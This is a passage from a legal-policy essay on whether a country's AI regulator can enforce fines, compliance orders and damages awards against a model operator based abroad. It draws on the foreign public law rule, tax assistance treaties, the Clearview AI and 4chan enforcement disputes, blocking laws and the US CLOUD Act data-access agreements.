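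The judges added that no binding decision required English courts to refuse to enforce all foreign public laws. They thought that even if Iran's claim did rest on public law, rejecting it would be contrary to British public policy, because states had agreed to help one another recover stolen antiquities. One of the agreements they cited was a 1970 UNESCO convention that Britain had ratified but not enacted into law, so a treaty can affect a court's view of good policy even when no statute implements it. C's regulator should not rely on this passage, though, because it was a fallback argument and governments agree less about AI than about looted antiquities.

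In *Pasquantino v United States* (2005), the host state itself prosecuted. The defendants had ordered liquor by telephone from discount stores in Maryland and smuggled it into Canada to avoid Canadian duty. Charged with wire fraud in the United States, they argued that a conviction would enforce Canada's tax law. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the United States was punishing the misuse of American telephone lines under an American statute, and that any benefit to Canada was incidental. It added that judges were not meddling in foreign affairs, since the executive had chosen to prosecute. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that the sentences depended on how much Canadian tax the defendants had evaded.

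The case shows how B could help C without asking its own judges to enforce C's law. B can create its own offence that depends on a breach of a foreign rule. Britain did this for antiquities in 2003 by making it a crime to deal in objects illegally removed from an archaeological site, even if the site was abroad and the law broken was foreign.

The ruling in the Danish case is narrower than the sum at stake suggests. Denmark withholds 27% of the dividends its companies pay to foreigners and refunds some or all of that tax to those covered by a tax treaty. The Danish tax authority alleged that fraudsters had obtained about £1.44 billion by submitting 4,590 refund applications for shares they never owned. A London judge dismissed its claims in 2021 as an attempt to enforce Danish tax law, but the Court of Appeal restored them. The dispute then gave Britain's highest court its first chance since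 1990 to consider the rule against enforcing foreign tax law, according to EAPIL's *SKATtered Dreams* (2023), a comment from an association of private international law specialists.

The Supreme Court let the claims go to trial. It held that the tax rule applies only where a foreign state is trying to recover tax that somebody still owes. Denmark alleged that the defendants had never owed any, and a judge in the court below had compared them to burglars breaking into the tax authority's safe. The result is odd, because Denmark may sue a stranger who poses as a taxpayer, but the rule would have barred its claim against a real taxpayer who had evaded the same sum by fraud. C's regulator is in the same position as a state suing the real taxpayer, because it wants money that somebody owes under C's public law.

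### How states lifted the rule for taxes

The Fourth Restatement says courts in the United States do not enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties unless a statute or an international agreement authorises them to. Many countries have made such agreements for taxes. The broadest is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which the OECD and the Council of Europe drew up in 1988 and opened to all countries in 2011. More than 140 jurisdictions take part.

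Under the convention, the state that is owed the tax asks the state where the taxpayer has assets to collect it. The claim must be enforceable in the requesting state, and normally the taxpayer must not be contesting it. The second state's tax office then recovers the money as if it were collecting a tax of its own. Anyone who disputes the existence or amount of the debt must do so in the requesting state, so the second state's judges do not have to interpret foreign tax law. The second state can refuse the request on grounds of public policy.

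A state may also join the convention while reserving the right not to collect foreign taxes, as the United States and Switzerland have done. A country that makes this reservation cannot ask other members to collect for it, which keeps the arrangement reciprocal. But a country that holds many foreigners' assets may expect to receive far more requests than it sends, and would then lose little by making the reservation. A country that hosts most of the world's servers faces the same imbalance.

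Britain is one of the countries where a treaty needs a statute before it changes domestic law. The Finance Act 2006 lets the government give effect to tax assistance agreements through orders that the House of Commons approves, so each new agreement doesn't need its own statute. In *Ben Nevis (Holdings) Ltd v Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (2013), the Court of Appeal allowed the British tax authority to use such an arrangement to pursue a company for South African tax.

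The law on antiquities shows how much domestic legislation matters. In 1994 Britain incorporated a European directive on stolen cultural objects into its law, which gave other member states a right to sue in British courts for the objects' return. New Zealand, after losing its carving, proposed that Commonwealth countries recognise one another's export bans. They adopted a scheme in 1993, but nothing concrete had come of it by the time the Court of Appeal reviewed it in *Barakat* fourteen years later.

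### Why the Hague Judgments Convention leaves out regulators' fines

States have also agreed to enforce one another's civil judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 has applied between the European Union and Ukraine since 2023, and Britain joined in 2025. It covers judgments in "civil or commercial matters" and expressly excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. A regulator's fine is an administrative matter. It also usually begins as an agency's decision, and the convention applies only to court decisions. If the company appeals and a court in C confirms the fine, there is a court decision, but the convention still doesn't cover it because the matter is administrative.

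The convention can cover a judgment even when a government was a party to the lawsuit. If C's health ministry buys access to a model and wins damages because the model does not work as promised, the convention can apply, since any customer could have brought the same claim. The drafters excluded cases in which a state exercises powers that only a state has, which is close to the test that English and Australian courts use. If the convention had covered fines, every member would have had to accept the others' regulatory policies in advance.

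### A fine, a compliance order and a damages award

Suppose the company with the model in B keeps nothing in C. C's regulator fines it 10 million for giving users dangerous instructions and orders it to stop. Separately, a court in C awards 200,000 in damages to a user in C who followed the instructions and was hurt. B's law follows the English cases, and B's only agreement with C is the Hague convention.

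B's courts would not enforce the fine, because it punishes a breach of public law and the money would go to the state. A judgment from C's own courts confirming the fine would not help, just as Wisconsin's judgment did not help Wisconsin. If the regulator sued for the cost of its investigation instead, B's judges would probably treat the claim as an indirect attempt to enforce the same law, as the American court did with Canada's claim for policing costs. The regulator would have a valid fine that it cannot collect, like those that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has imposed on foreign websites.

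The fine might still matter in B as a fact. Suppose the operator's contract lets it suspend customers who break the law of a country they serve. If it suspends the company and the company sues, a judge in B could look at C's law to decide whether the operator had kept to the contract. But the operator would have to be defending its own interests, because a defence raised to vindicate C's rights would count as indirect enforcement.

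The outcome is less certain for the compliance order, because it neither demands money nor punishes anyone. The company would argue that only a government can order a business to change its product for public safety, so C is asserting a sovereign right. The regulator could answer that no English decision makes every foreign public law unenforceable, and that consumer safety is very different from national security. A 2004 Australian decision partly supports this answer. A receiver appointed by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sued in New South Wales for the proceeds of a credit card fraud. The court allowed the claim because the receiver was trying to compensate the victims. A compliance order does not have that purpose, so the decision is only limited support for enforcing one.

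The regulator would probably lose. Its position is closer to Italy's in an old English case about the Medici archives. The judge stopped the London sale of papers that belonged to the Italian state, but not of privately owned papers that the family had exported illegally. Like Italy with the private papers, C does not own the model and only wants its prohibition obeyed. The order also faces a separate obstacle, since English common law traditionally enforces foreign judgments only for a definite sum of money.

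The damages award has the best chance of being enforced. Like Huntington, the user is enforcing a private right, and it does not matter that C's parliament created the right in an AI statute. B's judges would still ask whether the court in C had authority over the company. Under English common law, it did only if the company was present in C when the case began, had agreed to the court's jurisdiction, or took part in the case. A company that keeps nothing in C and ignores the lawsuit may therefore avoid enforcement in B.

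The Hague convention relaxes these conditions, but it doesn't suit AI very well. For a physical injury outside any contract, the act that directly caused the harm must have taken place in the state whose court gave judgment. The company will say that it built and ran the model in B. A paying subscriber has a better chance by suing on the contract, if the company had to provide the service in C and had deliberately sought business there. The convention doesn't cover judgments about defamation or privacy, so it can't help a user whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal. Where the convention does apply, B may refuse to enforce any part of an award that goes beyond compensation for actual loss.

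To allow for this, C's parliament could draft its AI law to give injured users a right to sue, or to let the regulator recover money on their behalf, as the American receiver did in New South Wales. Such claims have a reasonable chance in a foreign court without any new agreement. They are of no use against a model still in training, because it has not yet injured anyone.

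## Uncollected fines against Clearview AI and 4chan

Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, is in a similar position to the company in the example. Its staff, servers and money are all in the United States, which has not agreed to enforce other countries' data-protection orders. Several European regulators have nonetheless fined it and ordered it to delete its data. Britain's Ofcom has had similar trouble with 4chan, an American message board, although Ofcom can do more against 4chan within Britain than Italy can do against Clearview within its own borders.

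### Clearview AI

Clearview's software copies photographs of people from public websites, including social media. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, which the company stores with the photograph and the address of the page it came from. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system calculates a list for that picture, finds similar stored lists, and returns the matching photographs with links to their pages, which often give a name. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs.

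The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, even if it has no office there. On that basis, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. The Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million later that year. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

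Italy has received nothing from Clearview. Garante commissioner Guido Scorza told a conference in 2025 that it was as if the enforcement had never happened, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said Clearview had "disappeared", had never replied to the Garante's notices and had not deleted the data. He explained that no international convention ensures that an American company carries out an Italian decision.

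Fines can also go unpaid within a regulator's own country. The IAPP also mentions a newspaper's finding that Ireland's regulator had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed in the previous five years, though many of the companies it fines have their European headquarters in Dublin. Companies there can delay payment for years by appealing, but their money stays within reach of the Irish courts.

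Clearview's chief executive responded to the French order by saying that nobody can tell from a photograph on the internet whether the person in it is a French citizen. The difficulty is real, though the reply also suited Clearview. Lessig's pact relied on users presenting a credential, and a photograph copied from a website has none. Clearview could still remove people who send in a picture and ask to be removed, as it does for Californians.

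The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of British residents. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned both decisions in 2023 because the company's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered beyond the reach of the law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling. It held that foreign states are exempt but a private company that sells to them is not, and it sent the case back to the lower tribunal. Even if the Commissioner wins, the fine will still have to be collected in the United States.

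Lawsuits in the United States, Clearview's home country, have restrained it more effectively. An Illinois law on biometric data lets individuals sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave Americans whose faces Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company. Unlike the Garante, the plaintiffs had private claims and a court with power over Clearview.

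In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors bring charges, the managers could be arrested on entering Austria, as Lieutenant Demons was when the Lotus reached Constantinople, but they run little risk if they stay at home.

The Garante had more success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose privacy notice states that it stores data in China. When the company replied that it did not have to follow the GDPR, the Garante blocked the service in Italy. Blocking helps against a service that Italians use, but it would not stop Clearview, whose customers search for Italian faces from other countries. It would not stop a training run abroad either, because C has no traffic to block until somebody offers the finished model to people in C.

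### Ofcom's fines on 4chan

People post images and messages anonymously on 4chan, including pornography. Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of British users, targets Britain, or can be used in Britain and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there.

In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. The company did not provide them, and Ofcom fined it that October. Ofcom also threatened a further £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*. On 19 March 2026, Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* announced three more fines totalling £520,000. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000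 in fines* reports the daily penalties for the other breaches.

| Date | Breach | Fine | Penalty for each further day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not answering Ofcom's requests for information | £20,000 | £100 |
| March 2026 | No age checks to keep children away from pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| March 2026 | No proper assessment of the risk of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| March 2026 | Terms of service that did not explain how users are protected from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

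The daily penalties for the first breach totalled £6,000, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). The daily penalties imposed in March ran from early April to 1 June at the latest, so they could add at most about £48,000.

4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the March fines with a computer-generated picture of a giant hamster. He told LBC, a British radio station, that American lawyers joke that papers nobody has properly served are only good for hamster bedding. A regulator may need the host state's help even to serve an order in a form that its courts will recognise.

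### The American ruling of September 2026

4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, together with Kiwi Farms, another American forum. They wanted a declaration that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025).

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 without deciding whether the fines were valid. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people usually cannot sue a foreign government or its agencies in American courts. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity, such as a ministry buying computers, and the forums argued that this exception applied to Ofcom. According to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, they reasoned that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States, so content moderation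 must count as commercial. Contreras rejected this argument because Ofcom had acted as a regulator, and private businesses do not ordinarily do what it did.

Judge Contreras wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves". They could challenge Ofcom in Britain, or wait until it brought a British judgment to the United States and defend themselves then. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes two remarks from the opinion about that defence. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and Contreras cited a 1995 decision refusing to enforce a British libel judgment. An American court also might not have to enforce a penal judgment, even one compatible with the Constitution.

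Both sides overstated the ruling. Contreras held only that the forums could not sue Ofcom, but an Ofcom spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times said an American court had acknowledged Ofcom's right to investigate breaches of British law. Byrne treats the opinion as a preliminary verdict against the fines, but Contreras did not need either of his remarks to reach his decision, so they bind no other court. Byrne is still probably right about the outcome, because a fine payable to the British state for breach of a public duty closely resembles Wisconsin's penalty on the insurance company, which the US Supreme Court refused to enforce even for an American state.

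Ofcom has another reason to stay out of American courts. A foreign state that sues there loses its immunity from counterclaims arising from the same dispute. If Ofcom sued to collect its fines, 4chan could probably raise the constitutional claims that Contreras dismissed.

Byrne (2025), in *The Ofcom Files*, complains that Ofcom treated American law as irrelevant when 4chan relied on it, then claimed immunity under an American statute. The two positions are compatible, because Ofcom can believe both that British law governs a service offered in Britain and that American courts have no power over a British agency. But together they leave an American company unable to contest a foreign order in an American court until the foreign regulator tries to collect.

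### How much Ofcom has collected

In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), gave the regulator's figures at the beginning of October. Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined.

If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it does not, Ofcom often has to work with foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists to find the people and assets behind the website. Some providers have incorporated in places where the company register reveals little, apparently to make this harder. Even when Ofcom finds the assets, a foreign court may refuse to recognise the British judgment.

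Two weeks later Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs that nine of the 11 providers had not paid, though one of them was appealing and another's fine was not yet due. Dawes accepted that Ofcom would never recover some of the money if foreign courts obstructed it. But LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* also reports that two of the nine had introduced age checks and four had blocked British users, leaving only three still available in Britain without the changes Ofcom wanted. By the end of the month, according to LBC's *Ofcom 'chasing down' unpaid social media fines*, Dawes counted nine of the 11 as having complied or left.

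Ofcom can threaten these companies without foreign help. It can ask a British court for what the Act calls business disruption measures, which require payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. The court has power over the companies that must carry out these orders. Nobody has shown how much this threat contributed to sites' decisions to leave. A small pornography site that earns little from British visitors might leave simply because age checks cost more than those visitors bring in.

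To get an order, Ofcom must show that a site is still breaking its duties, so a site that has blocked British users can ignore its fine without risking one. Griffiths asked for the power to seek an order over an unpaid fine alone, and for orders that automatically cover copies of a site at new addresses. In early December 2026 Ofcom fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, and Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that all four had blocked British users.

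Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that supporters of the Act complain that it is a paper tiger. Ofcom's record of collecting fines is weak evidence for this, because it began with small services that presented specific risks, most of them abroad. Ofcom expects larger firms to pay more readily, and they usually have British assets it can seize. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the aim was to change behaviour and that enforcement was "not just fines or keeping score" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

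Byrne writes that 4chan has already allowed for the possibility that Britain might block the site, and that people could easily get round a block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Byrne also concedes that Britain has a sovereign right to block the site. The disagreement between 4chan and Ofcom is narrower than the insults suggest, since both accept that Britain may control what its own internet providers carry.

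C's regulator could use the same methods against a chatbot that runs in B. If people in C reach the model through an app made by a company in C, the regulator could order that company to stop sending requests to B and would not need a block. The regulator could not change the model this way, and the company in B could still offer it to people outside C.

### The objections to Ofcom's claim

4chan's supporters deny that Britain may make rules for 4chan at all, let alone collect money from it. In *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) argues that American companies without headquarters or assets in Britain do not have to follow British internet law. Byrne told LBC that Britain was trying to override 4chan's rights in the United States, including a strong right to free speech. In Byrne's view, these rights protect anonymous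 posting and let an American website refuse a foreign demand for age checks.

Another objection is that 4chan's owners have no vote in British elections, so they cannot help to remove members of Parliament who pass a bad law. In the email with the hamster, Byrne reminded Ofcom that Britain had lost the American Revolutionary War. The American colonists had rebelled partly because a parliament in which they had no representatives was taxing them.

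The law firm Mayer Brown makes a more general argument against European data and AI laws. Its *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025) objects that Europe claims authority over companies whose only connection with it is that people there can use their products.

Ofcom answers that a company must follow the rules of the places where it offers its service. Suzanne Cater, its director of enforcement, compared websites to toys, saying that no company may sell unsafe toys to British children, wherever it is based. Ofcom adds that the Act protects people in Britain and does not require a platform to restrict what anyone else sees.

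The comparison with a toy maker works best when a company is looking for British customers. A toy maker has to ship something to Britain, whereas 4chan only has to leave its website open. But 4chan could turn most British visitors away, as at least eight of the fined providers have done, without its American users noticing. This weakens the democratic objection, because a company can leave a country more easily than a colonist could escape Parliament's taxes at home. The objection is stronger where a site's only link with Britain is that it is accessible there and may cause harm, since its owners may never have wanted British visitors.

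The free-speech objection is stronger against some fines than others. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so the First Amendment does not rule out all such checks. Ofcom's largest fine on 4chan was for having no age checks. But the Texas law applies only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and 4chan can argue that checks on a mixed forum would burden ordinary anonymous speech. 4chan has a better case against the duties on illegal content, because some speech that is a crime in Britain, such as stirring up racial hatred, is often lawful in the United States.

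Both objections would be stronger if the United States agreed to collect Ofcom's fines. 4chan could not avoid collection by blocking British visitors after the event, and American officials would be enforcing a rule that no American legislature had passed.

### Blocking laws

A host state can go beyond refusing to help and pass a blocking law. Britain passed one of the best-known examples, though it now worries that foreign courts will obstruct British enforcement.

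Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 in response to American competition law, which awards a winning plaintiff three times its actual loss. The Act lets a British minister forbid British businesses from complying with foreign trade measures that harm British interests. In 1982 ministers used it to tell British companies to ignore an American embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Act also stops British courts from enforcing awards of multiple damages, and it lets a British company that has paid such an award recover the part that exceeds compensation. If an American court awarded $30 million for a loss of $10 million and the British company paid, it could sue the winner in Britain for $20 million.

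The European Union's blocking law of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions, including some against Cuba and Iran. A company can therefore face penalties whether or not it complies with the sanctions. Telekom Deutschland, a German company whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may not cut off a customer just to comply with those sanctions unless it has permission, but told national judges to consider whether restoring service would cost the company too much.

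The American SPEECH Act of 2010 protects speakers from foreign libel judgments. A Saudi businessman had won a libel suit in London against the New York author Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book that had sold 23 copies in Britain. Under the Act, an American court may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the speaker would have lost under American law too. An American can also ask for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable, without waiting for the winner to try to collect. 4chan wanted something similar, but the Act covers only defamation, and Ofcom's fines are not for defamation.

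Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go much further. According to Byrne, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, both would remove sovereign immunity from foreign agencies that try to censor Americans and let the people targeted sue those agencies in federal court. In late October 2026 the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

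Either bill would remove the ground on which Contreras dismissed 4chan's case. Ofcom would then risk an American lawsuit every time it sent an order to an American website, even if it never tried to collect a fine. Other countries could retaliate by removing immunity from American agencies, which also regulate companies abroad.

China adopted several blocking laws in 2021. Under rules from its commerce ministry, Chinese companies must report foreign laws that improperly stop them from trading with a third country, and the ministry may then forbid compliance. If a company complies anyway, those it harms can sue it in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows similar lawsuits against anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese people or organisations.

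China's Data Security Law matters more to an AI regulator because it bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official permission. If C asked a Chinese operator for a model's logs, the operator would need Chinese government approval before handing them over. Chinese authorities decide such requests under treaties or on the principle of equality and reciprocity, so C would probably need to offer the same help in return.

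## Data access agreements under the US CLOUD Act

Some governments that will not collect each other's fines have agreed to help each other's police obtain data. The United States has two such agreements in force, with Britain and Australia, under a 2018 statute called the CLOUD Act. The agreements are reciprocal and they work, but they cover only serious crime, so C's AI regulator could not use them. Police have a strong interest in such agreements. *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) cites a European Commission study that found that electronic evidence matters in about 85% of criminal investigations, and that in two thirds of those the police have to request it from a company in another jurisdiction.

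### Emails on a server in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking case. Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States. It withheld the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, although its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States.

The government argued that the relevant act would take place in the United States, where Microsoft would disclose the emails. On that view, the warrant was ordinary coercion at home, which the Lotus judgment permits. Microsoft argued that the act would take place in Ireland, which would make the warrant an exercise of American power on Irish soil, and that Congress had never extended the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to other countries. Ireland told the Supreme Court that it would consider a request under its legal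 assistance treaty with the United States, but American prosecutors considered that route too slow.

Microsoft lost at first and won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month and the justices dismissed the case as moot. Under the Act, a company subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is in the United States or abroad. The United States does not need Ireland's consent to obtain data stored there.

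The second part of the Act deals with foreign police who want data from American companies. American law forbids these companies to disclose the contents of communications to foreign governments. Breaking this rule can be a felony, as the former Google lawyer Richard Salgado told Congress in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025). This blocking law has good uses. If Iran ordered Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email, Microsoft could refuse because American law did not allow it. But the law also kept British detectives from getting such data directly from American companies, even when both the murder and the suspect were British. They had to ask the American government to obtain the data through an American court, which often took many months.

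The CLOUD Act lets the US government lift this prohibition for one country at a time. The Attorney General must certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress then has 180 days to reject the agreement. Lessig's pact did not specify who would decide which governments were fit to join, whereas under the CLOUD Act the host state decides for itself.

For CLOUD Act agreements, the United States acts as the host state even if the server is in another country, because US law binds the company that controls the data.

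### How a British order reaches an American company

If British police want a suspected smuggler's messages from an American email company, they first need an order under British law. Usually this is a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which a minister issues and a senior judge approves. To get evidence for a trial, the police can ask a judge for an overseas production order, under a statute that Britain passed in 2019 with the agreement in mind.

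The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* sets limits on orders for data. An order must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years and identify a particular account, person or device. Police may wiretap only for a fixed period, and only if no less intrusive method would produce the same information. The law of the state that issues the order determines whether the crime meets the three-year requirement, so the conduct does not have to be a crime in the other state.

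A Home Office unit, rather than the police, sends a British order to the company after checking it against the agreement and certifying in writing that it complies. For American orders, an office in the Justice Department does the same. The company returns the data directly. No American judge or official has to approve a British order, and Britain does not have to tell the American government about it.

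The company can object to the Home Office and, if that fails, to the US Justice Department. If the Department concludes that the agreement does not cover the order, the American prohibition on disclosure applies again. The company also keeps any objections it has under British law. But it may not know enough to object. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Providers Receiving Legal Process Subject to a CLOUD Act Agreement*, if an order does not name the crime, the company has to rely on the certificate that the crime is serious enough. The company is more likely to notice if the account belongs to an American.

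Under the agreement between the two countries, Britain may not target anyone in the United States, American corporations, or American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, including those living in London. The United States may not target people in Britain, but it may target British citizens elsewhere, such as a Briton living in Madrid.

Some restrictions apply after the company has handed over the data. American prosecutors need British permission to use it in a case where they seek the death penalty. British prosecutors need American permission to use it in a way that raises American concerns about free speech. Neither state had to change its criminal law to make the agreement.

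In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects how agencies use the agreement. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes high compliance, but also a disagreement with MI5, the domestic security service, over stored messages. An ordinary interception warrant collects up to six months of future messages, but some American companies were returning several years of stored ones. MI5 thought the judges needed to consider only whether it was right to target the person. The Commissioner disagreed and required every agency to state the period of stored data it wanted.

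The two governments must review compliance within the first year and periodically after that, and each sends the other annual totals. They may not take a dispute to any court. If they cannot settle a dispute, either can declare that the agreement no longer applies to a category of orders. The agreement expires after five years unless they extend it, and either can end it with a month's notice.

### Permission without compulsion

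According to the Justice Department's guidance, an order under the agreement has legal effect only under the law of the country that issued it. The United States only removes its own legal bar to disclosure, and no American court will compel the email company to obey. The common-law rule against enforcing foreign public law therefore does not apply.

A British order under the agreement is enough to get data from a company such as Google, which has staff and revenue in Britain and would face British penalties if it refused. A company with no staff or revenue there can safely ignore the order, as 4chan has ignored Ofcom's fines. Britain could still request that company's stored messages through an American court under the older legal assistance treaty.

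British companies have shown that permission to comply with a foreign order is not always enough, even when a company does not object to the order. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) summarises a report that the Justice Department sent to Congress in November 2024. The Department complained that some British companies were reluctant to answer American orders because they feared liability under British data protection law. Deedman and Propp add that some of these companies would privately prefer a British law that compelled them to comply, since nobody could then accuse them of volunteering their customers' data. They think neither government is likely to pass such a law, because it would contradict the design of the agreements. Britain planned instead to amend its data protection law to remove the doubt about liability.

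### What each side has sent

The same report to Congress gives the number of orders in the first two years, from October 2022 to October 2024.

| Direction | Orders | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to American companies | 20,142 | 20,105 under the Investigatory Powers Act, 37 overseas production orders |
| United States to British companies | 63 | 62 for stored data, 1 other |

Britain sent about 320 orders for every one the United States sent. Salgado had expected an imbalance because American companies hold so much of the world's data. Most British providers are telephone companies whose customers are largely in Britain, and the United States may not target people there.

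Britain has clearly benefited from the agreement. It told the Justice Department that the agreement contributed to 368 arrests and the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of drugs in the first half of 2024. These are Britain's own figures, and the report does not include the number of orders that produced anything useful. Most of the results are leads rather than evidence, because British courts generally do not admit intercepted material. Deedman and Propp point out that some agencies have to use interception warrants even for stored messages, so the total includes many orders that were not live wiretaps.

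The benefit to the United States is less clear. Congress had hoped the agreement would leave American officials with fewer treaty requests to process. But Britain kept making requests at the same rate, and nearly all its orders under the agreement were of a kind the treaty had never allowed. Salgado estimates that the agreement replaced at most 37 British treaty requests and perhaps 62 American ones, so it may have saved British officials more work than American officials.

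Congress also wanted to spare American companies from conflicting legal duties and to discourage other countries from passing aggressive surveillance laws. Salgado told Congress that some governments had arrested companies' employees to get data, or considered forcing companies to store it within their borders. A country that hosts most of the data can therefore have good reasons to sign even if it expects to send few orders. The agreement is reciprocal in that both countries have the same basic power to send orders, but most of the host country's benefit has to come from something other than using that power.

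### Australia, Canada and the European Union

The United States and Australia signed a similar agreement in December 2021, and it took effect in 2024. In June 2025 Salgado told Congress that the agreement did not seem to be fully operational and that, according to companies' published figures, Australia used it much less than Britain used its own.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* still listed agreements with only these two countries in May 2026, eight years after the Act. The United States and the EU announced talks in 2019 and resumed them in March 2023. Talks with Canada have also been slow. Britain had been preparing its surveillance laws for an agreement since 2013, and its legal system was already similar to the American one.

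The EU wants a narrower agreement than Britain's, one that excludes live wiretaps. Like Britain, it wants to keep its data out of death penalty cases. Deedman and Propp expect data protection to be a difficulty, because companies will need a clear legal basis in European law for answering an American order.

### Britain's demand for encrypted Apple data

The agreement lets an American company disclose the data it has, but Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts iCloud backups so that only the customer can read them. In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to be able to carry out later warrants. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that a later tribunal document recorded the notice as applying to iCloud users worldwide, though the tribunal was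 working from assumed facts because the government would not confirm that the notice existed.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new British customers in February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. Politicians in both American parties objected to the demand. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, called it an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that two Democrats, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren, asked the Attorney General to reconsider the finding that British law protected privacy well enough. The Justice Department had renewed that finding three months earlier.

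It is doubtful that Britain broke the agreement. The CLOUD Act bars agreements from creating any duty to decrypt data, but the Justice Department had told Congress that the duties in notices like Britain's came from British law alone. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) also objects to the word "backdoor", because the government gets no data under the notice until it obtains a separate warrant.

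American critics had a better argument, which was that the agreement made it more useful for Britain to force Apple to weaken its encryption. Without the agreement, American law would still have stopped Apple from giving Britain the contents of the backups. The agreement's ban on targeting Americans would not have protected them much, since the weakened encryption would have exposed their backups to hackers too.

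The United States could have declared the agreement inapplicable to orders that relied on such notices, as Deedman and Propp suggested. It could also have threatened to end the agreement, which would have hurt Britain far more because Britain sends nearly all the orders. The host state therefore gets leverage from the same imbalance that makes the agreement a poor exchange for it.

Gabbard announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after months of private talks between the two governments, which also involved President Trump and Vice President Vance, according to TRT World's *UK dropped request for backdoor access to encrypted Apple data*. Britain then issued a narrower notice covering only British users, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is Apple Suing the UK Government Again?* Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026.

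On 19 November 2026 the tribunal overruled the government's objections and confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that the tribunal will consider in 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues, among other things, that Britain cannot lawfully order the interception of communications outside the United Kingdom.

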